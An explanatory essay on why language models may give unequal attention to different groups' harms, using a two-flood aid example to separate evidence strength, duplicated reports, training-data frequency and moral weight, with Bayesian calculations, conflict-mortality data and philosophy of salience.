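# Evidence and Moral Concern in Language Models' Unequal Attention to Harms

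## What unequal attention to harms is, and what could explain it

When people ask large language models about suffering, such as a war, a famine or a flood, the replies often treat harms unequally. One group's losses get several paragraphs and an urgent tone, while another's get a line or nothing. Some of this is reasonable, because some harms are larger or better supported by evidence than others. But a group can also get more space merely because its name appears more often in the model's training text, or because the people who rated the model's answers during training liked answers about that group.

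Suppose a relief office asks a model to rank two floods, A and B, for aid and to divide a relief fund between them. Ten reports put flood A's death toll at 1,000, and one report gives the same toll for flood B. The floods are otherwise alike, as far as the reports show. The model ranks A first and assigns it about two thirds of the money. Why does it give A roughly twice as much attention as B?

Perhaps the evidence for A's toll is stronger. If ten reporters each went to A and came back with the same figure, the true number is unlikely to be 100. The lone report on B could contain a rumour or a typing error. A careful person would also trust B's figure less. How much more weight ten reports deserve depends on how reliable and independent they are.

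The ten reports may also all be copies of a single press release. In that case A has one piece of evidence, just as B does, and the model has counted it ten times. Ten independent witnesses would be much stronger evidence. Statisticians of political violence face the same problem. *Core Concepts*, a guide from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), explains that several witnesses often report the same killing, so analysts must match the records and count each event once. In some projects, HRDAG can also use the overlap between sources to estimate how many violations nobody recorded.

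A less comfortable possibility is that the model gives more moral weight to people at A. It may take both tolls of 1,000 at face value and still treat one death at A as about as bad as two at B.

Finally, the model may misuse the evidence it has. Suppose the report on B describes a survey team that went from house to house and listed the dead by name. A model that overlooks this excellent evidence, or misreads the figure in a table, will rank B too low without favouring anybody.

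Researchers are already proposing AI systems to help decide who gets aid first. *AllotNet* (2026) presents a small model for this task and argues that software is needed because aid budgets have shrunk severely and priorities can't be set by hand at scale. According to a humanitarian plan for 2026 that it cites, 239 million people are in need. The plan's target is to reach 135 million of them, and its core version covers only 87 million. *Toward Equitable Recovery* (2025) proposes an AI system for prioritising aid after floods in Bangladesh.

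### What counts as attention

In the two-flood case, attention means how much consideration a model's output gives a harm. This can be observed in whether the output mentions the harm, how long it discusses it, how urgent it rates it, what resources it assigns, and which harm it picks when it can pick only one. Engineers also use "attention" for a mechanism inside the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this mechanism as helping a model focus on the most relevant parts of its input. A model can do a lot of that internal calculation over the report on B and still give B no consideration in its output.

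The observable forms of unequal attention can give conflicting results, often for mundane reasons. Length is the worst guide to priority. If there are ten reports on A and one on B, the writer has more place names, dates and quotations to include about A, so a briefing on A will tend to run longer even if the writer considers B the greater emergency. "Send boats to B today" is short but gives B very high priority. Length also influences automated graders. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) warns that when language models compare pairs of texts, a ranking built by counting wins can reflect wordiness and formatting as much as quality. If the relief office used such a grader to sort flood reports, a long report on A could win on length alone.

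Ratings, rankings and sums of money look more solid, and Lukk (2026) uses all three in *FairFund-Bench*, a test of charitable aid decisions. A model rates the priority of a single appeal from 1 to 5 in one task, ranks several appeals in another, and divides $10,000 among several appeals in the third. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) also uses a rating and a ranking, and adds a yes-or-no answer.

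Ratings, rankings and forced choices can give different answers about the same two floods. On a 1-to-5 rating, both floods can score 5. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) notes from earlier work that models acting as scorers also tend to avoid the ends of a scale, so both floods might score 4, hiding a real difference. A ranking can instead make a small difference look like a large one, because one flood must come first unless the instructions allow ties. A forced choice can do the same, since a model that leans only slightly toward A may pick A every time.

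Dividing money shows the size of a gap, but the split also depends on other judgments, such as how much good the money will do. If the flood had washed out every road to B, a model might send B less money while rating it more urgent. So "twice the attention" means little unless the form of attention is specified. Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that a test's results apply only to the interface and wording it used.

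### How training shapes the output, and what an audit is

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that runs to trillions of tokens, as Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. Developers don't specify at this stage which disasters deserve concern. The model learns whatever regularities the text contains. If thousands of articles describe A's region and almost none describe B's, the model can write fluently about the rivers and towns in A's region but has little to draw on for B's.

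The training text is also a skewed sample of the world. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that most developers use at least part of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that favours news sites, wikis and blogs and leans heavily toward English. Developers then filter the pages for quality, and these filters also favour some kinds of text over others.

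A language model fresh from pretraining continues text and is a poor assistant, so developers use post-training to make it a useful one. In one common method, a judge compares pairs of answers to the same request and marks the better answer in each pair. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer would win. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its behaviour at the start of this stage.

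The judges were originally people, though Lambert observes that much of the feedback now comes from AI. People still take part. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in its Claude Opus 5 documentation that it engages workers through outside platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks. The pool of judges can be small; Ziems and colleagues mention one safety dataset for which Peking University hired 28 annotators.

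This kind of feedback can lead a model to give more attention to A even if no judge ever compares two floods. Judges may simply prefer detailed briefings, and the model may have details only about A.

People outside the company usually cannot inspect the training text or the feedback, so they audit what the finished model does. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* notes that "audit" can refer to a company's assessment of itself or to a rigorous review by independent outsiders. For language models, it mostly means sending in chosen inputs and comparing the outputs. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, call such tests black-box audits because they don't examine the model's internal workings, and propose manipulating those workings as well.

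Stanford HAI's *Using Algorithm Audits to Understand AI* (2022) describes a well-known 2013 audit by Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney. She examined the ads that Google's ad service placed beside searches for 2,184 names associated with race. Ads suggesting an arrest record appeared far more often with Black-sounding names. Google might have targeted those names on purpose, or its system might have responded to users who searched for them and clicked on arrest-related sites more often. The pattern of ads fits both explanations. The ranking of the two floods is ambiguous in the same way, and one can prove this formally.

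### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Much of the difficulty comes from confusing four things: how much harm there actually is, how well it is documented, how often it appears in training text, and how much moral weight a model's output gives to the people harmed.

The true harm is what actually happened, such as how many people flood B killed. Nobody can observe it directly, and even its definition leaves some room for interpretation. EM-DAT's *Specific Biases*, part of the guide to a widely used international disaster database, distinguishes deaths during a flood from later deaths, when sanitation fails and disease spreads. Sources report the later deaths less often, though these sometimes outnumber the deaths during the flood. Two floods with a reported toll of 1,000 each may therefore have killed quite different numbers of people.

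Documentation is the independent, checkable evidence about a harm, and it is only loosely related to true harm. In *Big Data, Selection Bias, and Mortality in Conflict*, Price and Ball (2014) give the example of a war in which observers record nearly every killing in the cities but few in the countryside. An analyst who trusts the raw records will mistake this difference in recording for a difference in violence and conclude that the violence is mostly urban. Disaster records are also uneven. EM-DAT acknowledges weaker coverage of sub-Saharan Africa, and Our World in Data's *Is the number of natural disasters increasing?* attributes part of the steep rise in recorded disasters since the 1980s to changes in reporting.

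These gaps can carry over into software that reads such records. *Causal Evidence Extraction and Triangulation in Crisis Reports using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that draws evidence from ReliefWeb, an online collection of humanitarian reports, and warns that the system may inherit ReliefWeb's uneven geographic coverage. According to In Development's *Disaster Data's Shaky Foundations Undermine Relief*, the disaster database EM-DAT requires at least two independent sources for each event. Flood B has only one report, so it might never enter the database, and a model that relied on the database would then leave B out of its ranking rather than place it second.

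Ten reports of a flood are still some evidence that it was big, because disasters with a high impact attract more coverage, as EM-DAT also notes. How strong that evidence is is an empirical question. For killings in Syria and Iraq, *Selection bias and the statistical patterns of mortality in conflict* examines how the chance that an event is reported, or the number of sources reporting it, varies with the event's size.

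Mention frequency is a cruder measure of how often a group, place or event appears in the training text. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) defines it as the number of times a name has occurred in the pretraining text up to a given step of training. A reprint adds as much to this count as an original investigation does. Suppose all ten reports on A repeat one minister's statement, while the single report on B is that house-to-house survey. B is better documented, but A has the higher mention frequency, so a model that relies on familiarity will judge A to be the better documented.

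Moral weight is how much a model's output counts one unit of harm to a member of a given group, independent of the evidence about that harm. Separating the two requires knowing the estimated harm, which is the size of the harm as the model judges it from its evidence. If the model estimates 1,000 deaths at each flood and still favours A, its output gives A's people more moral weight. People do this too; *AllotNet* lists people's favouritism toward their own group among the dangers in aid decisions, whether or not a machine is involved. The comparison has to concern the same unit of harm, though. If A's survivors had no clean water and B's did, extra help for A would meet a greater need and could be fair.

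### Why the cause matters

A relief office that dislikes the two-to-one split will want to fix it, and the right fix depends on the cause.

If A's toll rests on stronger evidence, the model may not need to change, and the useful step is to send an assessor to B. Ordering the model to split the money equally would do harm, because it would treat an unchecked claim like a checked one. Reported tolls can be manipulated. In Development describes how a government can keep a disaster out of EM-DAT by admitting to only nine deaths. If money followed any stated figure, those reporting tolls would have a reason to overstate them.

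If the model is counting copies of a report as separate evidence, the office needs better data, which it could get by tracing each report to its origin and merging the duplicates. The ReliefWeb system attaches the supporting passage to each piece of evidence it extracts, so a reviewer who compares those passages has a fair chance of noticing that ten claims all come from one report.

Neither step helps if the model gives A's people more moral weight. Its estimate of B's toll already matches the report, so a second and third report on B would change little. The developer would have to retrain the model with different feedback, or the office could use the model only to estimate the tolls and apply a published rule to turn them into money. *AllotNet* argues for a similar arrangement, in which the rule reflects the judgment of many cultures and a person makes the final decision.

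A model that misreads good evidence needs a different fix. The office might have the model list each toll and its source before ranking anything, and have someone check the list against the reports.

Unequal attention is harder to diagnose when nobody knows what went into the training text. The first remedy Ziems and colleagues propose is therefore for developers to document where the text came from and how they filtered it. Even with good records, a single answer can have several causes. A's evidence may justify somewhat more attention, the copies may increase it further, and a slight bias toward A's people may account for the rest. Merging the copies would then narrow the gap without closing it. If an office treated the whole remaining gap as prejudice and trained it away, it would also remove the extra attention that A's evidence justified.

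## When better documentation justifies more weight

Careful readers compare reports of a flood's death toll with what they already know about floods. Suppose that comparable floods have killed 200 people on average. A single report of 1,000 deaths might then be accurate, or it might exaggerate the toll of an ordinary flood. If the relief office took every report at face value, it would ignore the second possibility, put both floods at 1,000 deaths and treat them alike. Bayesian statistics, a set of rules for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, lets the office calculate how far one report, or ten, should move its estimate.

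The prior is the belief held before reading the reports. Here its mean is 200 deaths, and its standard deviation, which measures how far the death toll of a single flood typically falls from the mean, is 300. Suppose each report has an error with a standard deviation of 600 and is as likely to be too high as too low. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it is 90,000 for the prior and 360,000 for each report's error.

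LSHTM's *Calculating the posterior for the mean of a Normal distribution*, from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, derives the estimate for the case where both the prior and the errors follow the bell-shaped normal curve. Take any candidate value T for the true toll. Its misfit with the prior is (T − 200)² / (2 × 90,000). Its misfit with n independent reports that average 1,000 is n × (1,000 − T)² / (2 × 360,000). The plausibility of T falls exponentially with the sum of the two misfits, so the best estimate is the T that makes the sum smallest. At that point the slopes of the two terms cancel:

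(T − 200) / 90,000 = n × (1,000 − T) / 360,000

Solving for T and writing the result in general terms gives:

estimate = prior mean + k × (reported toll − prior mean)

k = prior variance / (prior variance + report variance / number of independent reports)

The number k runs from 0 to 1 and sets how far the reports move the estimate from the prior. Flood B has one report, so k is 90,000 / (90,000 + 360,000), or 0.2, and the estimate is 200 + 0.2 × 800 = 360 deaths. Flood A has ten reports. If they are independent, the report variance shrinks to 36,000, k rises to 0.71, and the estimate is about 771 deaths.

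So A's estimated harm is slightly more than twice B's, although every report on both floods gives the same figure. An office that divided its fund in proportion to estimated deaths would give A 68% of the money, almost exactly the split that looked suspicious at first. This is a belief-based gap, meaning that the model gives the two harms unequal attention because it estimates them differently, not because it counts a death at A for more than a death at B.

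### Where the prior comes from

With these numbers, k simplifies to n / (n + 4). The prior has the same influence as four extra reports, each giving a toll of 200. *Posterior mean* (2026) shows that the estimate in several common statistical models is also an average of the prior and the data, weighted by how precise each is.

Some consumer websites use the same method. *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a beer-rating site that adds ten imaginary average reviews to every beer. A beer with one five-star review therefore stays near the average, while a beer with a hundred gets close to five stars. GiveWell points out that the site doesn't justify choosing ten. The site's rankings changed dramatically when it apparently lowered the number.

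The flood estimates are just as sensitive to the prior. If the prior's standard deviation were 600 instead of 300, one report would justify an estimate of 600 and ten would justify about 927. A would then deserve roughly one and a half times B's share. The justified gap between ten reports and one therefore depends on the prior, so anyone who calls a gap justified has to say what prior they are using.

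More documentation can also lower the estimate. If comparable floods had killed 1,500 people on average, with the same spread of 300, the estimate for B would be 1,400 based on its single report, while the ten reports on A would lower its estimate to about 1,143. More of the money should then go to the poorly documented flood. Good evidence justifies a larger estimate only when it indicates more harm than the reader would otherwise have expected.

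Choosing the comparison group is also difficult. GiveWell asks whether an estimate for a deworming charity should start from the average for deworming charities, health charities or all charities. The office could likewise start from the average for floods in B's district, in its country or worldwide. If officials in the district have rarely counted the dead, the local average is too low, even though it seems the most relevant. The office would then discount a new report partly because nobody recorded the earlier deaths.

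The normal curve is a simplification too. With a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 300, it gives about a one in four chance that a flood killed fewer than zero people. GiveWell notes that the same method works on the logarithms of the quantities, which would rule out negative tolls. The estimates would change, but a single report would still move them less than ten independent reports would.

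### Why ten copies count as one report

The formula uses the number of independent reports, and the office hasn't checked whether its ten reports on A are independent. If all ten repeat one press release, they share its error, and averaging them doesn't reduce it. In that case the office should enter 1, which lowers A's estimate from 771 to 360, the same as B's, and an even split is fair.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same paper to check it. Two different newspapers that relied on one wire report would give him somewhat stronger evidence, perhaps because one of the editors called to check the story before printing it. Two newspapers that had each sent a reporter would give him stronger evidence still.

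A correlation, written ρ, can describe these cases in between. It is 0 when the errors in two reports are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. If every pair of reports has the same correlation, the variance of their average is the variance of one report multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n. For independent reports it would simply be the variance of one report divided by n. Comparing the two gives the number of independent reports that would be equally informative:

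effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The table applies this to flood A. Flood B keeps its single report and its estimate of 360, and the money follows the estimates.

| Reports on flood A | Effective number | k | Estimated deaths at A | A's share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of one report | 1 | 0.20 | 360 | 50% |
| Ten reports with ρ = 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.47 | 577 | 62% |
| Ten independent reports | 10 | 0.71 | 771 | 68% |

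Even a modest correlation sharply limits how much more reports can add. With ρ at 0.2, the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or 5, so even unlimited reports of this kind would raise A's estimate only to about 644. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called such upper limits "remarkably low". *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) reaches the same result for panels of experts, where a group of identical experts carries the weight of one, regardless of its size.

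Copying among news outlets is common enough to matter. Cage, Herve and Viaud (2019), in *The Production of Information in an Online World*, traced how stories spread through French online news and found that only 33% of the content was original. Other outlets reproduced a quarter of the stories in under four minutes, which leaves little time to check details such as a death toll.

An office can't solve the problem by keeping one report per flood, because that would also discard real confirmations. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) makes this objection to grouping news by event. The office has to group the reports by where their information came from, just as the newsroom rule that a story needs two sources counts sources, not publications. The same paper describes earlier work by Schuster and colleagues, which found that language models gave more weight to institutional sources when claims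 conflicted, but that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this.

Asking several models to check a death toll would add little independent evidence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges choose the better of two answers and compared their errors. The average correlation was 0.21, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were more accurate, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4. None of these models was estimating deaths, but an office that gets the same toll from three chatbots still should not count it as three confirmations.

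### Weak evidence does not show that a harm is small

The lone report on flood B raised its estimate from 200 to 360, so the estimate of 360 doesn't show that the flood was minor. Without any report, the estimate would have stayed at 200, and it should fall below that only if a deadlier flood would probably have produced a report. In a remote valley without a phone signal, the lack of a report is only weak evidence that few people died. A model that leaves out every harm with fewer than two sources in effect estimates those harms at zero.

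The estimate also has a margin of error. LSHTM's formula for the remaining variance gives a standard deviation of about 268 deaths for B and 160 for A, which leaves roughly a 9% chance that B was the deadlier flood. A briefing that called A's toll "higher" without qualification would omit that possibility.

The normal curve causes a further problem with very large harms. GiveWell works through a claim whose error is as large as the claim itself. In the flood example, that could be a report of 3,200 deaths with an error of 3,000. It would move the estimate only from 200 to about 230, which is less than the report of 1,000 did. When the error grows with the claim in this way, larger claims move the estimate less past a certain point.

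GiveWell regards this as a strength, because it protects donors from someone who threatens an unimaginable harm to get their money. But it is a problem for wars and disasters, where the worst events are many times larger than the typical one. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which keeps a widely used record of deaths in organised violence, attributes 75,340 deaths in Ethiopia to a single event. A normal prior like the one for the floods gives such a toll almost no probability, so anyone using it would dismiss early reports. A prior for atrocities should therefore assign more probability to extreme tolls.

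### Correcting for deaths that nobody reported

Many reports are too low because witnesses miss people, whereas the reports considered so far were as likely to be too high as too low. If witnesses report only a fraction d of the deaths, dividing the count by d gives the actual toll. For example, a count of 300 with d at 0.3 implies 1,000 deaths.

The correction has to come before the Bayesian estimate. Suppose that a count of 300 has an error of 180. Dividing both by 0.3 gives a toll of 1,000 with an error of 600, so the estimate is again 360. An analyst who skips the division gets about 274 and is more confident in it, because the error used is 180 instead of 600. More evidence makes the mistake worse: with ten independent counts like this one, the uncorrected estimate is about 297, while the corrected one is 771. If all ten observers stayed in the towns, their counts will agree closely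 but will all leave out the villages.

Finding d is the hard part. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) describes a survey of about 2,000 families across the Gaza Strip, which produced an estimate of at least 75,200 violent deaths between October 2023 and January 2025. The local health authorities had reported about 49,000, so d was about 0.65. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* (2025) instead builds incomplete reporting into a Bayesian model of deaths in the same war.

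Other conflicts give quite different fractions. *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of Afghanistan in which international news covered only 28.5% of the deadly insurgent-initiated events of 2008. It also cites estimates that Russia under-reports its own deaths in the war in Ukraine by 30%, while both sides overstate their opponent's losses. For the overstated losses, d is above 1, so the correction should lower the count.

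Given these figures, a fraction from one war can't simply be applied to another. Small errors in d also matter a great deal. If the true fraction behind the count of 300 is between 0.2 and 0.5, the toll could be anywhere from 600 to 1,500. A model that raised the count for every little-covered group by a fixed factor would be guessing, but so would one that used the raw counts, since that assumes d is 1 everywhere.

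### When uncertainty is a reason to investigate

GiveWell says that it generally prefers giving where there is strong evidence of a lot of good over giving where there is weak evidence of far more. Applying that preference mechanically to the floods could leave B without help permanently, because B gets no money while its evidence is thin, and the evidence stays thin if nobody goes there. One way around this is to estimate how much it would be worth to learn more.

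Suppose the office has one relief team, and the good it does is proportional to the flood's death toll. The toll stands in for the number of survivors in need. Assume that A's estimate of 771 is correct. For simplicity, assume also that there is a 20% chance that the report on B is right and 1,000 people died, and an 80% chance that it is badly wrong and 200 died. The average for B is 360, as before.

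If the office must act now, it should send the team to A, for an expected benefit of 771. Suppose it can first send an assessor who will find out B's death toll. There is an 80% chance that the toll is 200, in which case the team still goes to A, and a 20% chance that it is 1,000, in which case the team goes to B. The expected benefit becomes 0.8 × 771 + 0.2 × 1,000, or about 817. The assessment therefore raises the expected benefit by about 46, or 6%.

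Whether to send the assessor then depends on how much the delay would reduce the team's usefulness. If waiting for the answer would make the team about a tenth less useful, it should leave for A at once. If a drone could settle the question in an hour, the office should fly it first. Information is worth more when the choice is closer. If A's estimate had been 450, for example, the same visit would have been worth 110 units.

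A similar visit to A would be worth almost nothing, since A's estimate would have to fall by more than half before the office changed its decision. So the money should go to A, which has the better evidence, and the assessor should go to B. A model that recommends this is giving B serious attention, even though B would appear neglected in a test that measured only where the money went.

The assessor has to find new information. Clemen and Winkler found that the value of each additional source can drop very quickly when sources depend on one another. If the assessor called the official behind the original report on B again, the official would probably repeat any mistake in it, and the office would learn little.

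### What an audit can use as the true harm

An auditor checking whether a model gives a group too little attention needs a measure of how much harm that group suffered. Established databases, the obvious choice, also record only a fraction of the harm. If a model learned from the same news reports that a database drew on, it could omit the same deaths as the database and still get a perfect score.

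UCDP's record of war deaths is a good test of the problem because its compilers know its weaknesses well. Its coders rely on news, international organisations and local groups. When in doubt they enter the lower figure, so if a source reports only that "many" people died, they enter 3.

Vesco and colleagues asked these coders how far off the numbers might be. After holding a workshop with 15 coders, the researchers sent the coding team a questionnaire in 2023, and 13 coders answered. For possible database entries from 0 to 100,000 deaths, the coders estimated how likely the true toll was to lie in various ranges. For an entry of 13 deaths, one coder gave a 64% chance that the true toll was exactly 13, about a 22% chance that it was higher, and the remaining chance that it was lower. The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers to estimate the plausible toll for any entry.

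On average, the coders believed that the database undercounts deaths, and by a larger proportion in small incidents. The average plausible toll was more than two for an entry of one death and about 130 for an entry of 100. Above roughly 23,000 deaths, the coders thought the entries slightly too high on average. Two groups with 100 recorded deaths each may therefore have suffered quite different losses. If one group's deaths were recorded in 100 separate shootings and the other's in a single massacre, the expected tolls are over 200 and about 130.

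When the researchers added up all the events of 2020 to 2022, their estimate for Syria was almost 60% above the recorded total, while their estimate for Ethiopia was close to the recorded one. This is odd because they had picked Syria as a country with good information and Ethiopia as one with bad information. They attribute the result to Syria's total consisting of many small incidents, while one huge event dominates Ethiopia's. Ethiopia's total is also far less certain, with about a 10% chance that it is at least 10,000 too low and a similar chance that it is at least 10,000 too high.

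The odd result also arises because the researchers left the quality of information in each country out of the final model, so that it could be used for any event. An entry of 20 deaths therefore gets the same correction in Ethiopia as in Syria if the type of violence is the same. Yet the coders had said in the workshop that entries are almost certainly far too low where little information exists. An auditor who used the corrected figures to compare the two countries would miss much of the most important difference between them.

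The survey also cannot recover killings that never reached any source, and it records coders' beliefs, which cannot be checked against an independent count. The published version of *The underreported death toll of wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026) still presents the result as a better guide to uncertainty than the database's own low and high figures. That seems fair, since those figures were never meant as margins of error.

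*The uncounted dead* (2025), which uses evidence from Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, argues that the UCDP database's categories can mislabel a government's killings of civilians as "battle-related" deaths. An audit of concern for civilians would then start from too low a count of these killings, even if the total death count were accurate. Databases also differ in which conflicts they include. Some leave out any conflict with fewer than 500 or 1,000 deaths, as Our World in Data notes, and others include those with a few dozen.

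An auditor can rely less on any one record by using two that fail in different ways. Madureira, Niekler and colleagues did this in *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (2026) for German newspaper coverage of landslides abroad between 2000 and 2024. They used a language model to pick out 54,806 relevant articles, which contained only 25,294 distinct texts. They kept the duplicates because reprints add to media attention even when they add no evidence. They then grouped articles from nearby days into 4,567 "news events" and compared the number of events for each country with two outside measures.

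One was the disaster database EM-DAT, which lists 2,071 landslides for the period. The other was a World Bank hazard map, which predicts how many landslides each country should have in an average year. The researchers put all three measures on a common scale from 0 to 1 and calculated how much coverage each country would get if coverage tracked the outside measure. Most countries' actual coverage was close to that level.

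| Region | Share of news events | Share of EM-DAT landslides | Share of predicted landslides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 36% | 8% | 8% |
| Asia | 32% | 53% | 58% |
| Africa | 6% | 9% | 4% |

Europe receives far more coverage than either measure would suggest, and Asia far less. Africa's coverage looks too low compared with the database but too high compared with the hazard map. The two measures differ greatly for Canada, which ranks twelfth on the hazard map but has one entry in EM-DAT. German newspapers therefore report on it much more than the database would suggest and slightly less than the map would.

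Each measure misses some landslides. EM-DAT includes only events above a certain impact, such as ten deaths, so a landslide that blocks an Alpine road can make the German news and never enter the database. Madureira and colleagues suggest this could explain part of Europe's large share. EM-DAT also takes some of its information from press agencies, so a landslide that no agency noticed may be missing from both the newspapers and the database. Comparing the two would not reveal the gap.

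The hazard map doesn't have that problem, because it uses environmental observations. But its predictions can be wrong, and it predicts landslides whether or not anyone lives beneath them. Mongolia, for example, is the most under-reported country relative to the map, but a hillside can collapse there without hurting anyone. The study doesn't use either measure to count deaths. To measure harm, the map would have to be combined with figures on how many people live in the path of the landslides and how well their homes withstand them.

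The finding about Europe and Asia is still fairly solid because two measures with very different weaknesses support it. The results for Africa and Canada are not solid, but an audit using only one measure would have reported them with the same confidence.

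## When attention is unjustified even if every belief is true

Suppose the relief office's model has good evidence about both floods, estimates both tolls correctly and writes two briefings of equal length. The briefing on A opens with the teachers and shopkeepers who lost their homes. The briefing on B opens with an armed group that recruited in the district years ago, and mentions the homeless families only in its last paragraph. Every sentence in both briefings is true, but an official who has to choose between the floods will probably feel less for the people at B.

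Several philosophers have asked whether an ordering like this can be wrong even though it contains no error. They write about people and use "attention" to mean a person's mental focus, not the attention a model's output gives to a harm. They call something salient when it draws that focus without effort.

### Prejudice without a false belief

The Cambridge philosopher Jessie Munton argues in *Prejudice as the misattribution of salience* that a person can be prejudiced against a group without the false beliefs or dislike that prejudice is usually thought to involve. Prejudice can consist entirely in which information comes to mind most easily. Munton calls the pattern of what is easy and hard to bring to mind a salience structure, and counts a person as prejudiced against a group when the structure is "unduly organised" around that group. The information may be accurate and well founded,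 and the prejudice need not show in anything the person does.

Hear This Idea's *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines* gives the example of Mary, who holds a range of accurate beliefs about Muslims but thinks first of widely reported terrorist attacks when she hears the word "Muslim". Correcting her beliefs would not help, because they are already accurate.

In *Why Knowledge is Not Enough*, a Multiverses podcast interview, Munton explains the idea as a network. The network links a person to everything they could attend to next, and each link is weighted by how likely they are to follow it. Some items become hubs through which much of the person's thinking passes. Even a kind thought can become a hub. For example, a man might be delighted by a colleague's pregnancy and think of it whenever he thinks of her. He isn't hostile, but she would like him to notice her work.

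*Harmful salience perspectives* (Whiteley 2022) focuses on the person being thought about and argues that patterns of salience can harm people without any false belief. *A Woman First and a Philosopher Second* (Whiteley 2023) collects complaints about such patterns. The painter Jean-Michel Basquiat objected to being called a Black artist rather than simply an artist. Monika Korra, a Norwegian athlete who was kidnapped and raped, wants people to know her as a runner. Someone who thinks of her first as a rape victim believes nothing false but gives that fact too much prominence.

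Whiteley adds that too much attention to people's group identity can leave too little for the people themselves. Whiteley doesn't discuss language models, but the two flood briefings fit this description. Most of B's briefing is about the armed group, but an audit that counted words would find no gap because the briefing is as long as A's. If the office asked the model to write more about B, the added text might also be about the armed group.

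### What makes an ordering undue

Something always has to come to mind first, so an uneven ordering can't be a fault in itself. Hear This Idea describes parents who recall the good qualities of their unexceptional child, Esther, more readily than her bad ones. Hardly anyone would call that prejudice. In *Virtue and Salience*, Chappell and Yetter-Chappell (2016) suggest that friendship may even call for something similar. They are responding to philosophers who claim that good friends must believe better of each other than the evidence supports. They reply that any such demand concerns what friends find salient, so their settled beliefs can stay accurate.

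Munton's own standard, as she describes it to Multiverses, is that relevant information should be easy to reach and people should be able to move flexibly from one problem to another. The colleague's pregnancy is relevant to a discussion of parental leave but not to a review of her last project. Munton's football-loving son illustrates a lack of flexibility, since he organises even his knowledge of countries around football.

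In the flood example, what is relevant depends on what the office needs to decide. To decide where to send boats, it needs to know how many people are stranded and whether crews can reach them. The armed group belongs in the first paragraph if it might shoot at the boats, and at the end or not at all if it disbanded years ago. If A's district also once had an armed group and the briefing on A leaves it out, relevance probably doesn't explain why the briefing on B opens with one.

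Attending to the most relevant fact first may hurt someone even when it serves inquiry well. For a researcher who studies violence against athletes, the rape is the most relevant fact about Korra, and starting with it is good research. Korra can still want people to see her differently. Munton defines "undue" in terms of how well a person handles information, while Whiteley's complaint is moral, so an ordering of attention can pass one test and fail the other. According to the description of Munton's *Priority and Prejudice* (2025), prejudice can arise purely from how someone prioritises, orders or neglects information. A bookseller's summary adds that just societies should reduce the practical disadvantages of orderings that are best for gaining knowledge.

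People also disagree about which facts should come first. Whiteley reports that a US organisation promoting the employment of disabled people once recommended "person who is blind" over "blind person", to put the person first. Some disabled people rejected the practice, and the organisation later advised readers to ask each individual. A model that writes about thousands of strangers can't ask them, so any fixed rule will offend some of them.

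Mary might defend herself by saying that she cannot help what comes to mind. The philosopher Watzl would partly agree. In *The Rationality of Salience*, Watzl thinks people are generally entitled to attend to whatever draws their attention, just as they are generally entitled to believe what they appear to see without first testing their eyes. One argument is that nobody could act without relying on salience. Another is that when something draws people's attention, it feels like a demand from the situation, and they implicitly grant that demand some authority. Watzl also argues that the mental system behind salience is generally good at finding what most needs attention.

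But the permission covers only where Mary looks, not what she concludes or chooses. It weakens if she has a reason to distrust what draws her attention, for example because she learns that her newspaper reports attacks by Muslims more heavily than similar attacks by others. And it doesn't make her attention morally acceptable. Watzl leaves open whether a harmful pattern of attention can still be rational, so Mary may be reasonable in following her attention at first and still be wronging the people she thinks about.

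### Whether attention can be wrong apart from its effects

Watzl argues in *The Ethics of Attention* that people can be answerable for their attention because attending is something they do, even though part of it is involuntary. One example is a reader of job applications who dwells on the strengths of candidates from one group and the weaknesses of candidates from another. In a longer version of the essay, Watzl adds that philosophers should scrutinise attention as closely as belief, since it explains about as much about how people think and act.

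The unfair reader presumably also hires the wrong people, so the example doesn't show that attention is ever wrong by itself. Whiteley separates that question from the harm that some patterns of salience do through the beliefs and actions they encourage. Whiteley describes an experiment by Bruckmüller and colleagues in which some participants explained how women lead differently from men, and others how men lead differently from women. The first group endorsed more gender stereotypes, although both groups were making the same comparison.

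Whiteley also claims, more boldly, that some patterns of attention are disrespectful in themselves. Whiteley's character Terry notices men's faces and voices, but notices women's bodies first. Suppose that Terry never forms a demeaning belief and always behaves well. Many women would still object if they found out. A sceptic could answer that they object because most men who attend to women in this way eventually act on it. We can't easily imagine Terry without drawing on that experience, so the example doesn't settle the matter.

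Korra's case is harder for the sceptic. Whiteley understands harm as a setback to a person's interests, and Korra has an interest in how other people see her. If they see her first as a victim, they set back that interest directly, whatever else they believe or do. The sceptic would have to say that nobody has a legitimate interest in what others notice about them, which few people would accept about their own lives. So attention can probably be wrong apart from its effects, at least when the person has good reason to care about it.

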